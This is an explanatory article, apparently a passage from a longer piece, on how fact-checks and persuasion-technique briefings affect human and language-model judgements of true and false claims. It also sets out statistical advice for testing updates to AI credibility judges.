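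In the United States, coverage without context lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 points and raised doubt about true ones by nearly as much, which is close to blanket scepticism. Fact-checks of a person also raised doubt about true claims, but they reduced belief in false ones more than three times as much.

The effects varied by intervention and country, although according to the paper's abstract, all the interventions reduced belief in false information and also harmed the credibility of factual information. Tips on spotting fake news didn't significantly increase doubt about true claims in any of the three countries, and no intervention had a significant effect in Hong Kong. Hoes and colleagues had designed the tips on bias to avoid adding scepticism, but these tips increased scepticism in the United States and Poland without reducing belief in false claims.

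They also compared the gap between ratings of true and false claims. In the United States, only the two kinds of fact-check widened the gap. In Poland, the only significant effect came from coverage without context, which narrowed it. Average ratings are an unreliable measure of discernment, so an AUC for each group would have been useful.

In a follow-up in the United States one week later, all of the effects had disappeared, including the added doubt. A single post is therefore unlikely to make anyone cynical for long. People who see such posts every week may respond differently, and since they already tend to doubt true news too much, even a small increase in doubt would be unwelcome.

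Training can improve discernment without a detectable rise in suspicion. In a 2026 study of intelligence analysts, training raised d′ by 0.36 with no significant shift in the criterion. For someone with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward either answer, that gain would raise accuracy from 69% to 75%. But "no significant shift" may mean only that a study was too small to detect one. To show that suspicion hasn't risen, researchers need to choose the largest increase they would accept and check that the confidence interval excludes anything larger.

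### Briefing language models on persuasion

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Tong Guo and three colleagues tested something close to inoculation on AI judges. They had a language model identify the persuasion techniques in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined. They used the results to write a briefing that lists 13 groups of techniques, how common each is, and which tend to occur together.

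They then asked GPT-4o mini to rate 240 false and 40 true claims about the same recent events on a scale from 1 (not believable) to 7. The model answered as 50 different simulated Americans. It did this under five conditions:

- no briefing
- a prompt to consider whether the claim is accurate
- the briefing on persuasion
- a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false
- the briefing and the reminder together

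The reminder also included instructions for the model to judge plausibility separately from style, and to doubt only claims that were both heavily persuasive and implausible.

| GPT-4o mini | Rating gap between true and false claims | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 0.77 | 0.682 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.77 | 0.666 |
| Reminder only | 1.00 | 0.686 |
| Briefing only | 1.61 | 0.818 |
| Briefing and reminder | 2.06 | 0.812 |

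Adding the reminder to the briefing widened the rating gap from 1.61 to 2.06 but didn't raise the AUC, so the model moved its ratings further apart without getting better at ranking true claims above false ones. The reminder on its own widened the gap by 0.23 points and also barely changed the AUC. For this model, nearly all of the gain in discernment came from the briefing.

Gemini 2.5 Flash responded differently. The next table covers the 40 true and 105 false claims for which Gemini's response was that it had no factual basis for judging.

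| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average rating of true claims | Average rating of false claims | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.88 | 0.680 |
| Accuracy prompt | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 | 0.701 |
| Reminder only | 5.45 | 4.17 | 1.29 | 0.742 |
| Briefing only | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.44 | 0.602 |
| Briefing and reminder | 5.40 | 3.44 | 1.96 | 0.812 |

The briefing alone halved Gemini's gap, from 0.88 to 0.44. Gemini believed true claims less but rated false claims the same, so a test with only false claims would have found no effect. This was worse than blanket scepticism, because Gemini also became less able to tell true claims from false ones, with its AUC falling from 0.680 to 0.602.

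With the reminder added, belief in true claims rose slightly above its original level, belief in false ones fell by almost a point, and the AUC reached 0.812. A plausible explanation is that Gemini had been treating any sign of persuasion as evidence of falsehood until it was reminded not to. Guo and colleagues didn't test this directly. They could have checked whether the true claims that lost the most belief were the ones in which Gemini had detected a persuasion technique.

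The true claims were mostly plain statements of fact, such as the length of the parade route at the Paris Olympics or the number of leaders at a conference. A language model wrote all 240 false claims, and for 192 of them it was given information about persuasion techniques from the same research as the briefing. So the briefing taught the judge to look for techniques that the researchers had helped put into the false claims. As with the inoculation games, this makes the briefing look more useful than it might be on false claims written by people, or on true claims written to persuade.

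The very small p-values in the paper can also make the result look more certain than it is. They reflect how consistently the 50 simulated people responded, but all 50 came from one model and rated the same 40 true claims. A different set of true claims could give a different result.

### The same briefing for people

Guo and colleagues also gave human versions of the five conditions to 749 American adults. Each participant rated 20 claims, seven of them true.

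The main result was not significant. The average rating gap was 2.05 without a briefing and 2.28 with the briefing and reminder, a difference of 0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.58), so the briefing may have helped noticeably or not at all. Average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.80, which was just significant (p = 0.047), but only when three people who had entered through a leaked link were excluded. With them included, p was 0.20.

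The evidence is better for claims that participants found unfamiliar. The briefing and reminder widened the gap by 0.42 points on those claims and by only 0.04 on familiar ones. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and the difference in the briefings' effect between familiar and unfamiliar claims was clearly significant. However, people rated their familiarity after reading the briefing, so the briefing could have influenced those ratings. More people also dropped out of the groups that received the briefing (15% against 8%), so those who stayed may have been more motivated.

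For people, the second half of the paper's title, "without breeding cynicism", has stronger support than the first half. The briefing left average belief in true claims almost unchanged, at between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups. Guo and colleagues could rule out any change larger than 0.3 standard deviations, a limit they had chosen in advance. Belief in false claims fell from 3.03 to 2.80.

### Running the test on an AI judge

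Tests of AI judges need a control condition as much as tests of people do. A second run of the old version serves the same purpose as the groups that played Tetris. If the change is a long briefing, the tester should also try an irrelevant text of the same length, because any extra text in the prompt can affect a model's answers. If the change has several parts, the tester should run each part separately. Guo and colleagues found Gemini's problem only because they had tested the briefing without the reminder.

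The test set should include genuine items that share the features the judge has learned to look for. If a briefing warns about appeals to fear, the set needs frightening but true claims, such as an accurate hurricane warning, as well as false claims in a calm tone. An update that works only on frightening falsehoods and calmly stated truths will do badly on this set.

The set also has to be large enough to detect a realistic improvement. For a judge with a d′ of 1.5 and an unbiased threshold, if each version judges a different set of 500 genuine and 500 fake items, the 95% margin of error is about 0.24 for the change in d′ and 0.12 for the change in c. A test of this size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a d′ gain as large as the analysts' 0.36. Using the same items for both versions usually narrows the margins, because item difficulty no longer varies between runs.

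The margin of error for c is half the margin for d′, so a small test can detect added suspicion while missing an equally large gain in discernment. A significant shift in c without a significant change in d′ therefore doesn't show that the update only made the judge more suspicious, unless the confidence interval for d′ also rules out a worthwhile gain.

Reading the items whose verdicts changed also helps. Suppose an update flags 40 more fakes and 15 more genuine items. If the 15 genuine items are a random mix, a higher threshold may fix the problem. If most of them are emotional but accurate reports from war zones, the judge has learned to treat emotion as a sign of fakery, and the developer needs to correct that before anyone uses it on war news.
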